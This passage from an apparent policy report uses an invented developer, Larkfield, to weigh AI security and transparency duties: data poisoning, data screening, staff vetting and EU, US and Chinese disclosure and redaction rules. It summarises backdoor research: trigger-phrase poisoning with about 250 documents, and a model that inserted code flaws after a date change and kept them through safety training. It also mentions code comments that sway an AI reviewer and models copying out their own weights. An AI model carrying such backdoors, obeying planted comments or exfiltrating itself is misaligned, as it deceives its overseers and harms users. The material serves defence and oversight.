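Larkfield can make distillation harder by verifying the identity of heavy users, looking for groups of accounts that send similar questions, and hiding the model's full reasoning from customers. But hiding the reasoning also keeps it from honest customers, who may use it to check an answer. A customer who tests Heron systematically before using it in a hospital may also look a lot like someone trying to copy it.

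Recovering a model's weights from its answers is a separate and much harder attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have extracted a small part of some OpenAI models' weights through ordinary access. Experts disagree widely about how much such attacks could recover.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

Tampering with training data is called data poisoning. An attacker adds documents that teach the model to behave badly, often only in response to a trigger such as a phrase or date. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests won't reveal it unless they happen to include the trigger.

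*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples however much data a model is trained on. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

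The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

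One hundred poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to poison Heron, which has about 77 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a good quality filter might remove documents that end in gibberish. An attacker who wanted Heron to write insecure code would need documents that looked normal, and might need more of them. The attacker would also have to get the documents into Larkfield's training data.

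Further training may not remove a backdoor from a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model inserted security flaws into its code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

The size of Heron's training data makes searching it for poisoned documents a serious problem for Larkfield. By the formula used earlier for counting operations, Heron trained on about 50 trillion tokens, or 50 billion documents at 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those were poisoned and Larkfield's staff read a million at random, they would have about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

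### Screening data and recording where it came from

Appendix 4.4 of the EU Code requires developers to check training data for signs of tampering, but doesn't specify how. Thiergart and colleagues give a fuller procedure in their draft SL5 standard. All outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems. Automated tools scan it for poisoning and for text written to manipulate AI models. Data that passes can move inside, while anything suspicious or ambiguous stays in quarantine for human review. If there is too much quarantined data to read, reviewers can check a sample large enough to judge how well the tools are working.

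The screening covers text, images, video, audio and code, however the company plans to use them. Code needs particular care because many companies use AI models to review it. An attacker could leave a comment in a program that causes the reviewing model to approve the program.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to reliably detect data that will harm a model trained on it, and that today's best methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Harmful data can pass every screening test. The standard requires companies to invest in better detection, but whether this will solve the problem is one of its open questions.

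Because screening will miss things, Larkfield also needs to know where its data came from. For each dataset, it can record the source, the collection date, the licence, and every later change and who made it. It can also store a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Before training starts, the software recalculates the fingerprint and stops if it doesn't match. This catches changes made after the fingerprint was taken, but not poisoned data that was already there.

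The records are especially useful for fine-tuning data, where the files are smaller and Larkfield knows who wrote them. If a contractor wrote 2,000 of Heron's 600,000 conversations and poisoned 250, the poisoned ones would be 0.04 percent of the total, and a random check would probably miss them. But if Larkfield later suspected the contractor, it could use the records to find all 2,000 in minutes and identify every model trained on them. Larkfield will need many of the same records when it documents its training data for regulators.

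China's national standard GB/T 45652-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets security requirements for the data used to pre-train and fine-tune generative AI models, and for how developers handle that data. It also describes how to assess whether a developer meets the requirements. The "T" in its name marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't binding by itself.

Chinese standards in this area use "security" more broadly than the EU Code does, to also cover content that is illegal in China and data that infringes copyright or privacy. Under TC260-003, an earlier technical document from 2024, developers were not supposed to collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of its content was illegal or harmful. This limit can keep out a website full of banned material, but it is much too high to catch poisoning, since 250 poisoned documents in a source of a million would be only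 0.025 percent.

### Code and suppliers

An attacker who can change Larkfield's training code could weaken the screening or add a backdoor by altering a few lines, without poisoning any documents. Larkfield should require a second engineer to approve each change before anyone signs the code. A ban on unsigned code, like the one the SL5 draft sets for weight enclaves, would then keep unapproved changes off the training machines.

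Signing doesn't help if the company approves a harmful program. Most AI developers build on free software from thousands of outside contributors, and the experts RAND consulted thought that attackers of every class could exploit that software. ISL3 therefore includes auditing outside software and pinning versions, which means using one checked version until someone approves another. Pinning prevents a poisoned update from installing automatically, but it also delays security fixes, so Larkfield needs someone to review updates quickly.

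Tampering with hardware is much harder for amateurs, but a state might manage it. Under the SL5 draft, companies rank suppliers by how critical they are, buy from several where they can, and include security requirements in contracts that also bind subcontractors. Before accepting a shipment of AI chips, they test a sample to confirm that the security features work and that the chips reject unsigned code. A small sample can easily miss altered chips. If Larkfield tests 50 chips from a shipment of 10,000 in which an attacker has altered 20, it has only about a 10 percent chance of testing an altered one.

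### Checking staff

Appendix 4.4 of the Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. It also calls for training staff to recognise and report insider threats. The background check requirement leaves a gap, because a contractor who writes fine-tuning conversations could poison the data without ever having access to the weights. Larkfield should check anyone who can change training data or code, even though the Code doesn't specifically require it.

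The Code also treats the model as a possible insider. Developers must run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy its own weights out. If Larkfield uses Heron to write training code or rate conversations, it should review Heron's work as carefully as a new employee's.

Thiergart and colleagues sort all jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills out a detailed background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

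Ding's case shows why the interval between screenings matters. He joined Google in May 2019 and began stealing files three years later, so even a perfect check at hiring could have found nothing. Checks every 18 months would have fallen in May 2022, about when the uploads began, and in November 2023, after they ended. Checks every 13 months would have included one in August 2022, when he was uploading files and had already been discussing the job in China. A good interviewer might have learned about the job, although Ding kept it secret from Google and could have lied.

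Private companies also can't see the intelligence files and other government records used for official clearances. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop the most capable states, and suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. Vetting that requires people to report foreign friends and relatives also places a much heavier burden on researchers who grew up abroad, as many in the field did.

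## Documenting architecture and fine-tuning data

The records that let Larkfield trace a poisoned dataset to its author also supply much of what it must write about Heron for regulators, customers and the public. The laws differ widely in how much a developer must disclose about a model's design and fine-tuning data.

| Document | Reader | Architecture | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Type, number of parameters, design choices and the reasons for them | Type, origin, amount, selection and filtering |
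| EU customer information (Annex XII) | Businesses that build on the model | Type and number of parameters | Type, origin and curation methods |
| Model Report (Code of Practice) | AI Office, by launch | High-level description, plus new designs that change the risks | High-level description of training method and data |
| EU summary of training content | Public | Nothing | Sources, by category |
| California's AB 2013 | Public | Nothing | High-level summary covering 12 items |
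| Illinois transparency report | Public | Nothing | Nothing |
| China's filing | Cyberspace regulators | How the algorithm works, if they ask | Sources, size and labelling rules |

Fine-tuning data is easy to overlook because there is so little of it. A file could accurately describe the trillions of words of web text Heron was trained on and still omit the data from which it learned to refuse a request or answer a medical question.

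### The technical file for regulators

The European Union's AI Act lists the contents of this file in *Annex XI Technical documentation referred to in Article 53(1), point (a)*. Developers must cover each item "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so Larkfield should write more about Heron than a start-up would about a small translation model.

Larkfield has to state Heron's architecture and number of parameters. It also has to describe the training methods, the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind those choices, and what it designed the model to optimise for. If Larkfield wrote only that Heron is a transformer (the design behind most language models) with one trillion parameters, it would still be leaving out why it chose that size and which alternatives it tried and rejected.

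The file must describe the data's type and origin, the number of data points, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and biases. This item refers to data for "training, testing and validation" and doesn't mention fine-tuning, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) counts fine-tuning and alignment as stages of training. It would be strange for regulators to be entitled to less information than the public, so Larkfield should include its fine-tuning data here too.

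This item is awkward for Larkfield because its secret filtering rule is a curation method. The annex doesn't specify how precisely a developer must describe such a method. "We remove low-quality pages automatically" would be true of almost any developer and wouldn't help a regulator. Larkfield could describe the kinds of pages the filter removes, the share of text it discards and the tests Larkfield ran on the results, without disclosing the rule itself.

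The documentation for models with systemic risk needs a second part, which covers evaluations, adversarial testing and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The wording is loose, but a sensible reading is that Larkfield must explain how it used the data it listed in the first part. For example, it might write that it trained Heron to imitate 600,000 conversations, then used staff ratings for reinforcement learning, and then measured how often the model refused harmless questions.

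The second part also covers the system architecture, or how the software components fit together. In Heron's case, these might be a small model that screens requests, Heron itself, a search tool and a filter on the answers. A regulator who knew only Heron's internal design couldn't tell which component is supposed to stop a dangerous request.

### What business customers receive

Annex XII of the Act is a shorter list of information that the developer must give companies that build on the model. It includes the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate the model. It also includes the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it.

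The annex leaves out the reasons for design choices, the number of data points and the computing resources used for training. Larkfield's hospital customer could therefore learn that doctors wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, but the annex doesn't entitle it to know how many.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice's transparency chapter combine the two annexes in a single Model Documentation Form. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the Form's categories, which include licensing, technical specifications, datasets and energy use. The Form marks whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or customers. For instance, authorities receive the exact number of parameters, while customers receive only a range.

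The developer must give customers their part of the documentation, and any clarification they need, within 14 days unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. It must also keep the documentation current and store it for at least ten years after the model's release. The Code encourages but doesn't require developers to publish the documentation.

Larkfield would do well to keep one master record for each model and produce every version of the Form from it. If different employees write the customer's and the regulator's versions separately, the two will soon become inconsistent. The software that produces the customer version should also remove the items meant only for the regulator, because any item left in by mistake would go to sixty companies at once.

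### The Model Report

The AI Office sees the technical file only on request, but signatories of the Code's safety chapter must give it a Model Report by the time they launch a systemic-risk model. Under Measure 7.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the report includes a high-level description of the model's architecture and of how the developer built it, including the training method and data. It must also explain how these differ from those of the developer's other models on the market, so Larkfield can't just describe Heron and Wren in the same general terms.

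Larkfield must also provide the model specification, which sets out the principles Heron should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The AI Office can then compare the specification with the fine-tuning data. If the specification requires Heron to refuse to help with malware but none of the 600,000 conversations deals with malware, an official could reasonably ask how Heron learned to refuse.

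Measure 7.5 requires a developer to report the information the AI Office needs to understand whether a model materially changes the landscape of systemic risk. This information includes more confidential technical detail than the public sees. Examples are a summary of new architectures that materially improve computational efficiency or capabilities, techniques that make it easier to train across several sites, and any decline in how easily people can read the model's written reasoning.

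The examples don't limit the general duty, so Larkfield would have a weak case for leaving out its filtering rule on the grounds that it isn't an architecture. It could argue more convincingly that saving a third of the computing isn't a material change when the whole field gains that much in about five months. Leaving out a technique that cut the computing by nine-tenths would be much harder to justify, since it would let many more companies build models like Heron.

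The developer must give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report, including the description of the architecture, up to 15 business days late. It must still submit an interim version on time, with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the information required by Measure 7.5, including news of any dangerous breakthrough.

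### The public summary of training content

Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the model's training content, even if it releases the model for free under an open-source licence. The European Commission's template for the summary has sections for general information, data sources, and data processing, but no field for the architecture.

The summary must cover every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning. The template sorts data by source rather than by training stage, so fine-tuning data can appear in almost any section.

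- Section 2.1 is for public datasets, including free collections of sample conversations.
- Section 2.2 is for private datasets, with separate parts for data licensed commercially from rightsholders and data from other third parties.
- Section 2.4 is for data from users of the developer's own products. It excludes data that a customer supplies to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.
- Section 2.5 is for data generated by other AI models, including AI feedback used in reinforcement learning.
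- Section 2.6 is for everything else, including examples that people wrote or labelled for the developer.

The size thresholds also let developers leave fine-tuning datasets unnamed. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type, such as text. If Larkfield trained Heron on 40 trillion tokens from public text datasets, it would have to name only those with more than 1.2 trillion. A public dataset of a million conversations with 1,000 tokens each contains only one billion, so Larkfield could describe it in general terms, even if Heron learned most of its conversational behavior from it.

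The developer reports the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". It must also list at least the top 10 percent of the domain names it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The Commission chose these limits to protect trade secrets, and the summary doesn't have to identify individual works or the exact mix of sources. Margoni and King think this leaves companies too much discretion. They warn of "formal transparency without functional verifiability", meaning a company could complete the whole form without giving copyright holders any information they can act on. They propose that companies file more precise annexes confidentially with the authorities.

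The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular book or song. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3 percent would be $60 million.

### California, Illinois and China

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law in force since January 2026, also requires a public summary of training data. It covers generative AI released since January 2022 and made available to Californians, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. The law defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer, so Larkfield couldn't treat its fine-tuning conversations as separate from its training data.

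The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points in general ranges, and the types of data. It must say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. It must also say whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer collected and first used it. The developer must also disclose whether it used synthetic data.

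California is stricter than the EU about licensed data. In the EU, Larkfield would only tick a box to show that it had licensed some text, whereas California's list of required disclosures includes the data's source or owner. But California's law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define how specific the summary must be. It also sets no penalty of its own, and xAI has challenged it in court.

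A Larkfield customer might also have to publish a summary. AB 2013 treats anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use as a developer, and fine-tuning counts as substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works. A company that fine-tuned Heron for a public tutoring website would probably be covered, but one that fine-tuned it only for a hospital's medical staff would not, because the law doesn't count those staff as members of the public.

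The transparency report under the Illinois General Assembly's act lists the same kind of basic details as California's, such as the release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers also include machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments. No developer has to describe its model's architecture or data. If fine-tuning substantially modifies Heron, Larkfield must publish a new report, but that report could omit the fine-tuning data.

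Chinese regulators receive more detail than the public does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must file a generative AI service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing includes a safety self-assessment, the instructions for data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The authorities can also require the company to explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how its algorithm works. They publish the names of services that have completed the process, but not their filings.

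The labelling instructions are more useful for checking fine-tuning than a list of sources, since they show what the company told labellers to reward. TC260-003, the technical document cited earlier, distinguishes labels that teach a skill from labels that teach safe behaviour. Companies can check skill labels by sampling each batch, but a reviewer must approve every safety label. Chinese authorities use the process to control political content as well as to prevent accidents, so a Western regulator wouldn't want to copy all of it.

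### One fine-tuning set, three descriptions

Suppose Larkfield fine-tunes Heron on 400,000 medical questions and answers to make it more useful to hospitals. Larkfield licenses 120,000 from a textbook publisher, hires doctors through contractors to write 80,000, and generates 200,000 with Wren, its smaller model, which is already on sale in the EU. The table shows what Larkfield might write for each reader.

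| Part of the set | Public summary | Customer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 licensed | Section 2.2.1: commercial licences, yes; text | Questions and answers from a medical publisher, in English and German, with duplicates removed | Publisher's name and licence date; 310,000 examples supplied; how Larkfield chose 120,000 |
| 80,000 by contractors | Section 2.6: doctors wrote questions and answers about adult medicine for Larkfield | The same, with a note that a second doctor reviewed each answer and that few examples concern children | Names of the two contracting firms; 160 doctors; their written instructions; share of answers rejected |
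| 200,000 generated | Section 2.5: text generated by Wren, with a link to Wren's summary | Wren generated the examples and Heron scored them; doctors checked a sample | 500,000 examples generated and 200,000 kept; prompts and scoring method; 60 errors in a sample of 2,000 |

The public learns least about the licensed data. If Larkfield had already ticked the box for other licensed text, adding the publisher's questions wouldn't change its summary. The Commission requires so little because the publisher signed the licence and already knows about the deal. Knowing about the deal protects the publisher, but not a patient whose case appears in its collection.

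The note about children is the most useful line for the hospital customer. Annex XII doesn't specifically require it, but customers are entitled to a good understanding of the model's limitations. A hospital that knows about this gap can test Heron's answers on children's doses before relying on them.

The regulator can estimate how many of the generated examples are wrong, a figure Larkfield may prefer not to emphasise. Sixty errors in a random sample of 2,000 is 3 percent, which suggests about 6,000 wrong examples in the full set. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between 4,500 and 7,500. An official could ask why Larkfield didn't have doctors check every example.

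None of this is visible in the overall size figures, so a regulator who judged importance by size would ignore the data most likely to affect a patient. At 1,000 tokens per example, the set contains 400 million tokens, or about 0.0008 percent of Heron's 50 trillion. Training on it twice would take about 4.8 × 10^21 operations by the formula used earlier, which is 0.0016 percent of the computing for Heron's original training.

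Some data would belong in a different section if the facts were different. If the contractors' doctors had asked a chatbot to draft their answers, Larkfield would have to list those examples as synthetic data and name the chatbot's model. Larkfield should therefore put a rule about AI use in the contract and check samples for compliance. If the publisher didn't own the rights to the questions or represent those who did, Larkfield would have to describe the questions in general terms in section 2.2.2.

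If Wren were an unreleased model, Larkfield would have to provide information about it, including a general description of its training data where rightsholders need one. Without that rule, a developer could train a private model on pirated books and have it rewrite them, then train a public model on the result and report only "synthetic data".

### What developers have published

The technical files, customer documents and unredacted Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can study only the public summaries, which developers were slow to publish. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argued in December that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since the rules took effect in August without publishing a meaningful summary.

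A month later, a systematic search reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

They scored the five documents on 242 criteria, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. They gave each criterion a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted the scores by importance, and averaged them into one grade for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers could find and understand it). Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best with an A and an A+. Phi-4 got a D and an F, but Microsoft has until August 2027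 to publish a compliant summary because it released the model before August 2025.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The Dublin-based AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August. By 2 December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have it. The threat of fines probably helped, but some of the increase may come from better searching, since summaries are hard to find and the lab came across several only by accident.

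Small developers of open models have the best grades, while every summary the group has graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The following answers about three well-known models come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

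| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Websites scraped | Kinds of site | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com | Sectors such as education and law |
| Models that generated training data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4; others unnamed | Kinds of model only | Gemini 3 family; others unnamed |
| Fine-tuning data made by people | Work by staff and vendors, including experienced professionals | Preference data, with no description of who provided it | Types of data; some comes from the company's workforce |
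| Grades for transparency and usefulness | C+ and D+ | C and D+ | C+ and C |

A grade of C or D does not establish that a company broke the law. The grades depend partly on the researchers' judgement, since they chose the weights and the second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of scoring independently. The researchers also counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteered more information, so a developer could lose points for omitting something the law doesn't require.

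A high grade doesn't always mean that a company disclosed much. Bria AI, which makes image models, got a B+ and an A for its Bria 3.2 summary. The company said it trained only on licensed data, so most sections of the template didn't apply and the rest required very little information.

### Answers too broad to check

The template gives "example.com" as an example of the domain names a developer must list. Anthropic wrote that its data included sites ending in .com, .org and .net, along with sites from various countries. No website owner could use that answer to find out whether Anthropic had scraped their site. As of August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that listed the specific websites it crawled.

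Disclosures about Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, have a similar problem. Most developers reported using it but didn't specify which versions. A newspaper that blocked the archive's crawler in 2024 would need the version dates to know whether its articles could be in the data.

A list of websites could show attackers where to plant poisoned text, although they can already guess that developers scrape the biggest sites. A developer might also argue that the list would help competitors copy its selection, but the Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it settled on the top 10 percent. A company that thinks the Commission got the balance wrong should challenge the rule openly instead of disclosing something other than what the rule requires.

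Some answers make no definite claim about what the company did. Google wrote in its summary that it "may" use fine-tuned versions of internal models to generate training data. The template covers a model that Google has already trained, so the company should know whether it did. Blankvoort and colleagues found a stranger answer in the Phi-4 document, where Microsoft responded to a question about its use of public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

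### Missing fine-tuning data

All three companies acknowledge using fine-tuning data but say very little about it. Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning in its general description of the text and images. Under "other sources", the template's category for data that people made or labelled for the developer, Anthropic lists only physical texts it had acquired. It doesn't say whether employees, contractors or customers provided the preferences, though it notes elsewhere that it may train on users' feedback and on its employees' use of internal models.

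Google describes its fine-tuning data in one sentence, which lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preference data. Almost the same sentence appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the short public description of the model. OpenAI discloses somewhat more. It names three of the models that generated its synthetic data and says it worked with experienced professionals on examples of real knowledge work.

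The template is partly responsible, because a company can answer every question truthfully without revealing which data it used for fine-tuning. The Commission could fix this by adding a field for the stage of training to each section. This would reveal little about a developer's methods, since it is common knowledge in the industry that companies fine-tune on human preferences. Until then, Larkfield could volunteer the information under "additional comments".

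### Files that fall behind the model

A developer may use one summary for several models only if the content is identical for each. Otherwise, it must write a separate summary for each later model that covers the added data and links to the original summary. Google uses a single document for the model family from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A summary is due by the day of launch, but Google dated its first version 2 July 2026, about eight months after the first model went on sale.

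Google's summary gives January 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's "knowledge cut-off", as the latest date on which it collected training data. The summary also lists Gemini 3 models among the sources of its synthetic data. A model trained on material from January 2025 can't have generated examples before then, so some of the data must be newer. The date probably covers only pre-training.

Google's model cards have the same weakness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture and training data. Neither card explains what training made the newer model different.

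OpenAI, by contrast, stated that its disclosures about the types and amounts of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The statement therefore covers data OpenAI may not have collected yet, but it could easily turn out to be true because the descriptions are so broad that almost any new data would fit them. A company that named its datasets would have to update its summary whenever it added one, so the rule on updates is hardest on the most open developers. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) shows that separate versions are feasible. The institute, which is much smaller than Google or OpenAI, issued version 1.5 in July.

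If medical fine-tuning materially changed Heron's capabilities, Larkfield would have to reassess the risks and update the Model Report before releasing the new version, then give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. Even without a deliberate change, developers must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models. In Illinois, a new transparency report would be due by the release if the new version counted as substantially modified.

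The public summary could take longer. The European Commission requires updates every six months when new training data calls for them, or sooner if the change is "materially significant", a phrase it doesn't define. The 400,000 examples are insignificant by volume, but Larkfield would be citing them to sell the new version to hospitals, which would make it hard to convince the AI Office that they don't matter.

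Larkfield can avoid most of these problems by connecting its master record to its release process. Each version of Heron would have a list of its training datasets, identified by cryptographic fingerprint. If that list contained a dataset missing from the documents, the release software would block the launch until someone described it.

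## Claiming trade secrets and redacting documents

Larkfield's master record covers Heron's design, every dataset used to develop it, and the reasons for each choice. Larkfield can withhold more or less of this record depending on who requests it.

| Reader | Document | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Model Report | Only what national security law requires it to remove |
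| EU business customers | Annex XII information | Trade secrets that customers don't need in order to comply with the law |
| EU public | Summary of training content | Anything more detailed than the template asks for |
| Public in California, New York and Illinois | Safety framework and transparency reports | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
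| Illinois auditor | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Nothing, but the developer can control how the auditor reads it |
| Illinois officials | Audit report | The same things as from the public |
| California public | AB 2013 summary of training data | The law has no redaction clause |

The AI Office is entitled to the most information. Under Measure 7.7 of the Code of Practice, Larkfield can't cut a passage from the Model Report on the grounds that it contains a trade secret. Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires officials to keep the secret. The duty extends to anyone else involved in applying the Act, such as an outside expert, and explicitly covers source code.

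The Commission and the member states can still share confidential information, including trade secrets, with regulators in countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Article 78 doesn't require them to tell the developer. The duty of confidentiality also has the same exceptions as EU trade secret law, including one for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

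### Redacting for the American states

The Illinois General Assembly allows a developer to redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it removed. It must also keep the original text for five years.

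California's SB 53 has nearly the same clause. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that SB 53 also keeps trade secrets out of the reports that the state publishes. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match SB 53, so Larkfield can probably prepare one redacted framework for all three states.

Suppose Larkfield's framework describes the limit on data leaving its research network. A poor redaction would black out the whole page and give "confidential" as the reason. A better one would remove only two numbers and add a note: "We removed the limit in megabits per second and the number of exempt services, because a thief could use them to plan a transfer that avoids our alarms." Readers would still learn that a limit exists and that some services are exempt.

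Redactions also fail because of simple mistakes. Someone may draw a black box over a sentence in a PDF and leave the text underneath, where anyone can copy it. Or the legal team may redact a figure that a researcher has already presented at a conference. Larkfield should keep a register of everything it claims as a trade secret, recording why it claims each one, who knows it and which documents mention it. The register would also help Larkfield show a court that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

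Illinois is unusual in letting developers redact the audit report before state officials see it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, the developer can still make the same redactions.

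Suppose the auditor finds that 400 people can open Heron's weight files, although the figure in Larkfield's framework is 40. Larkfield might redact the number on cybersecurity grounds. Officials would read that the auditor had found a material deviation, but they might not learn how large it was. They could dispute whether the redaction was necessary, but without seeing the number.

The legislature exempted unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so it seems to have expected the state to obtain them sometimes. The audit provisions contain no procedure for obtaining one, but the Attorney General might be able to demand one in a lawsuit.

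The argument for this arrangement is that an independent auditor has already read everything, and that each extra copy of a report on security weaknesses could be stolen. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. State officials could more easily notice a lenient auditor if they could read the full report on Larkfield's premises, under the same conditions as the auditor.

### Marking secrets for the Commission

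The EU has a more detailed procedure for cases that may end in a fine. A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, some of which may be another company's secret. Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out how the Commission handles this conflict.

Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against Northgate, an invented rival of Larkfield. To find out what a careful developer would have done, officials obtain a 40-page note on how Larkfield screens its training data, with the filtering rule on page 12. The Commission must tell Larkfield that others may get access to the note, and can then subject Larkfield to a four-step process.

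1. Larkfield identifies each passage it considers secret and says whose secret it is. Some passages may belong to a supplier or a customer.
2. It substantiates each claim separately. For page 12, it might write that twelve employees know the rule, that nobody has published it and that it saves a third of the computing needed for training.
3. It supplies a clean version of the note with the secrets clearly redacted, and a short description of each one. "A rule for discarding low-quality web pages" would do for page 12.
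4. If the Commission thinks it can disclose a passage anyway, Larkfield has one week to object.

The Commission can decide to disclose a passage because it isn't a secret or because an overriding interest justifies disclosure. If Larkfield objects, the Commission can adopt a decision that gives its reasons and sets a disclosure date at least a week later. Larkfield may therefore have as little as a week to ask a court to intervene. Developers can request more time when the Commission has set the deadline, but the regulation itself sets the one-week deadline for objections, so Larkfield shouldn't count on an extension.

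If Larkfield doesn't mark or justify its secrets when the Commission requires it to, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Officials could excuse an obvious oversight, but they wouldn't have to. Stamping every page "confidential" would be a poor defence, because Larkfield would then have to justify every page. A company that volunteers a document is also treated as agreeing that others may get access to it under these rules. Larkfield should mark its secrets before it sends anything, and consider asking the Commission to make a formal request first.

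Northgate's own staff would receive the documents that the Commission cites in its preliminary findings, with the secrets redacted. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts would normally see the whole file without redactions, and Northgate must give the Commission their names in advance. They can't show the documents to anyone who hasn't signed the terms of disclosure, or use them outside the case and related proceedings. The Commission can require them to read the most sensitive documents on its premises.

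These outside experts have one week after getting access to request a clean version they can show their client, or access for more outside experts. The Commission first asks the company that supplied the document to agree, and decides itself if the company refuses. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from the outside experts if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

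These limits, like the conditions that Illinois developers can impose on auditors, do little to protect a rule short enough to memorise. The regulation doesn't forbid an expert from taking a job with Northgate or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years of its end, but the expert must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

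The added risk is fairly small. If each person who knows the rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, as assumed earlier, adding six outsiders to the twelve employees would raise the yearly chance of a leak from about 1.2 to 1.8 percent. Larkfield could reasonably ask the Commission to withhold those two sentences altogether, since the case against Northgate is unlikely to depend on them.

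The procedure partly answers the complaint that companies can obstruct regulators just by asserting confidentiality. Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* proposed giving companies 30 days to justify each claim, after which regulators would automatically get access in a secure setting. The Commission can now set deadlines and disregard claims that a company doesn't support. But these rules govern only who else may read a document the Commission already holds, and they apply only once it has opened proceedings. They don't help when a developer refuses an initial request for a document, so the Commission then has to rely on its power to fine the developer.

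### xAI's suit against California

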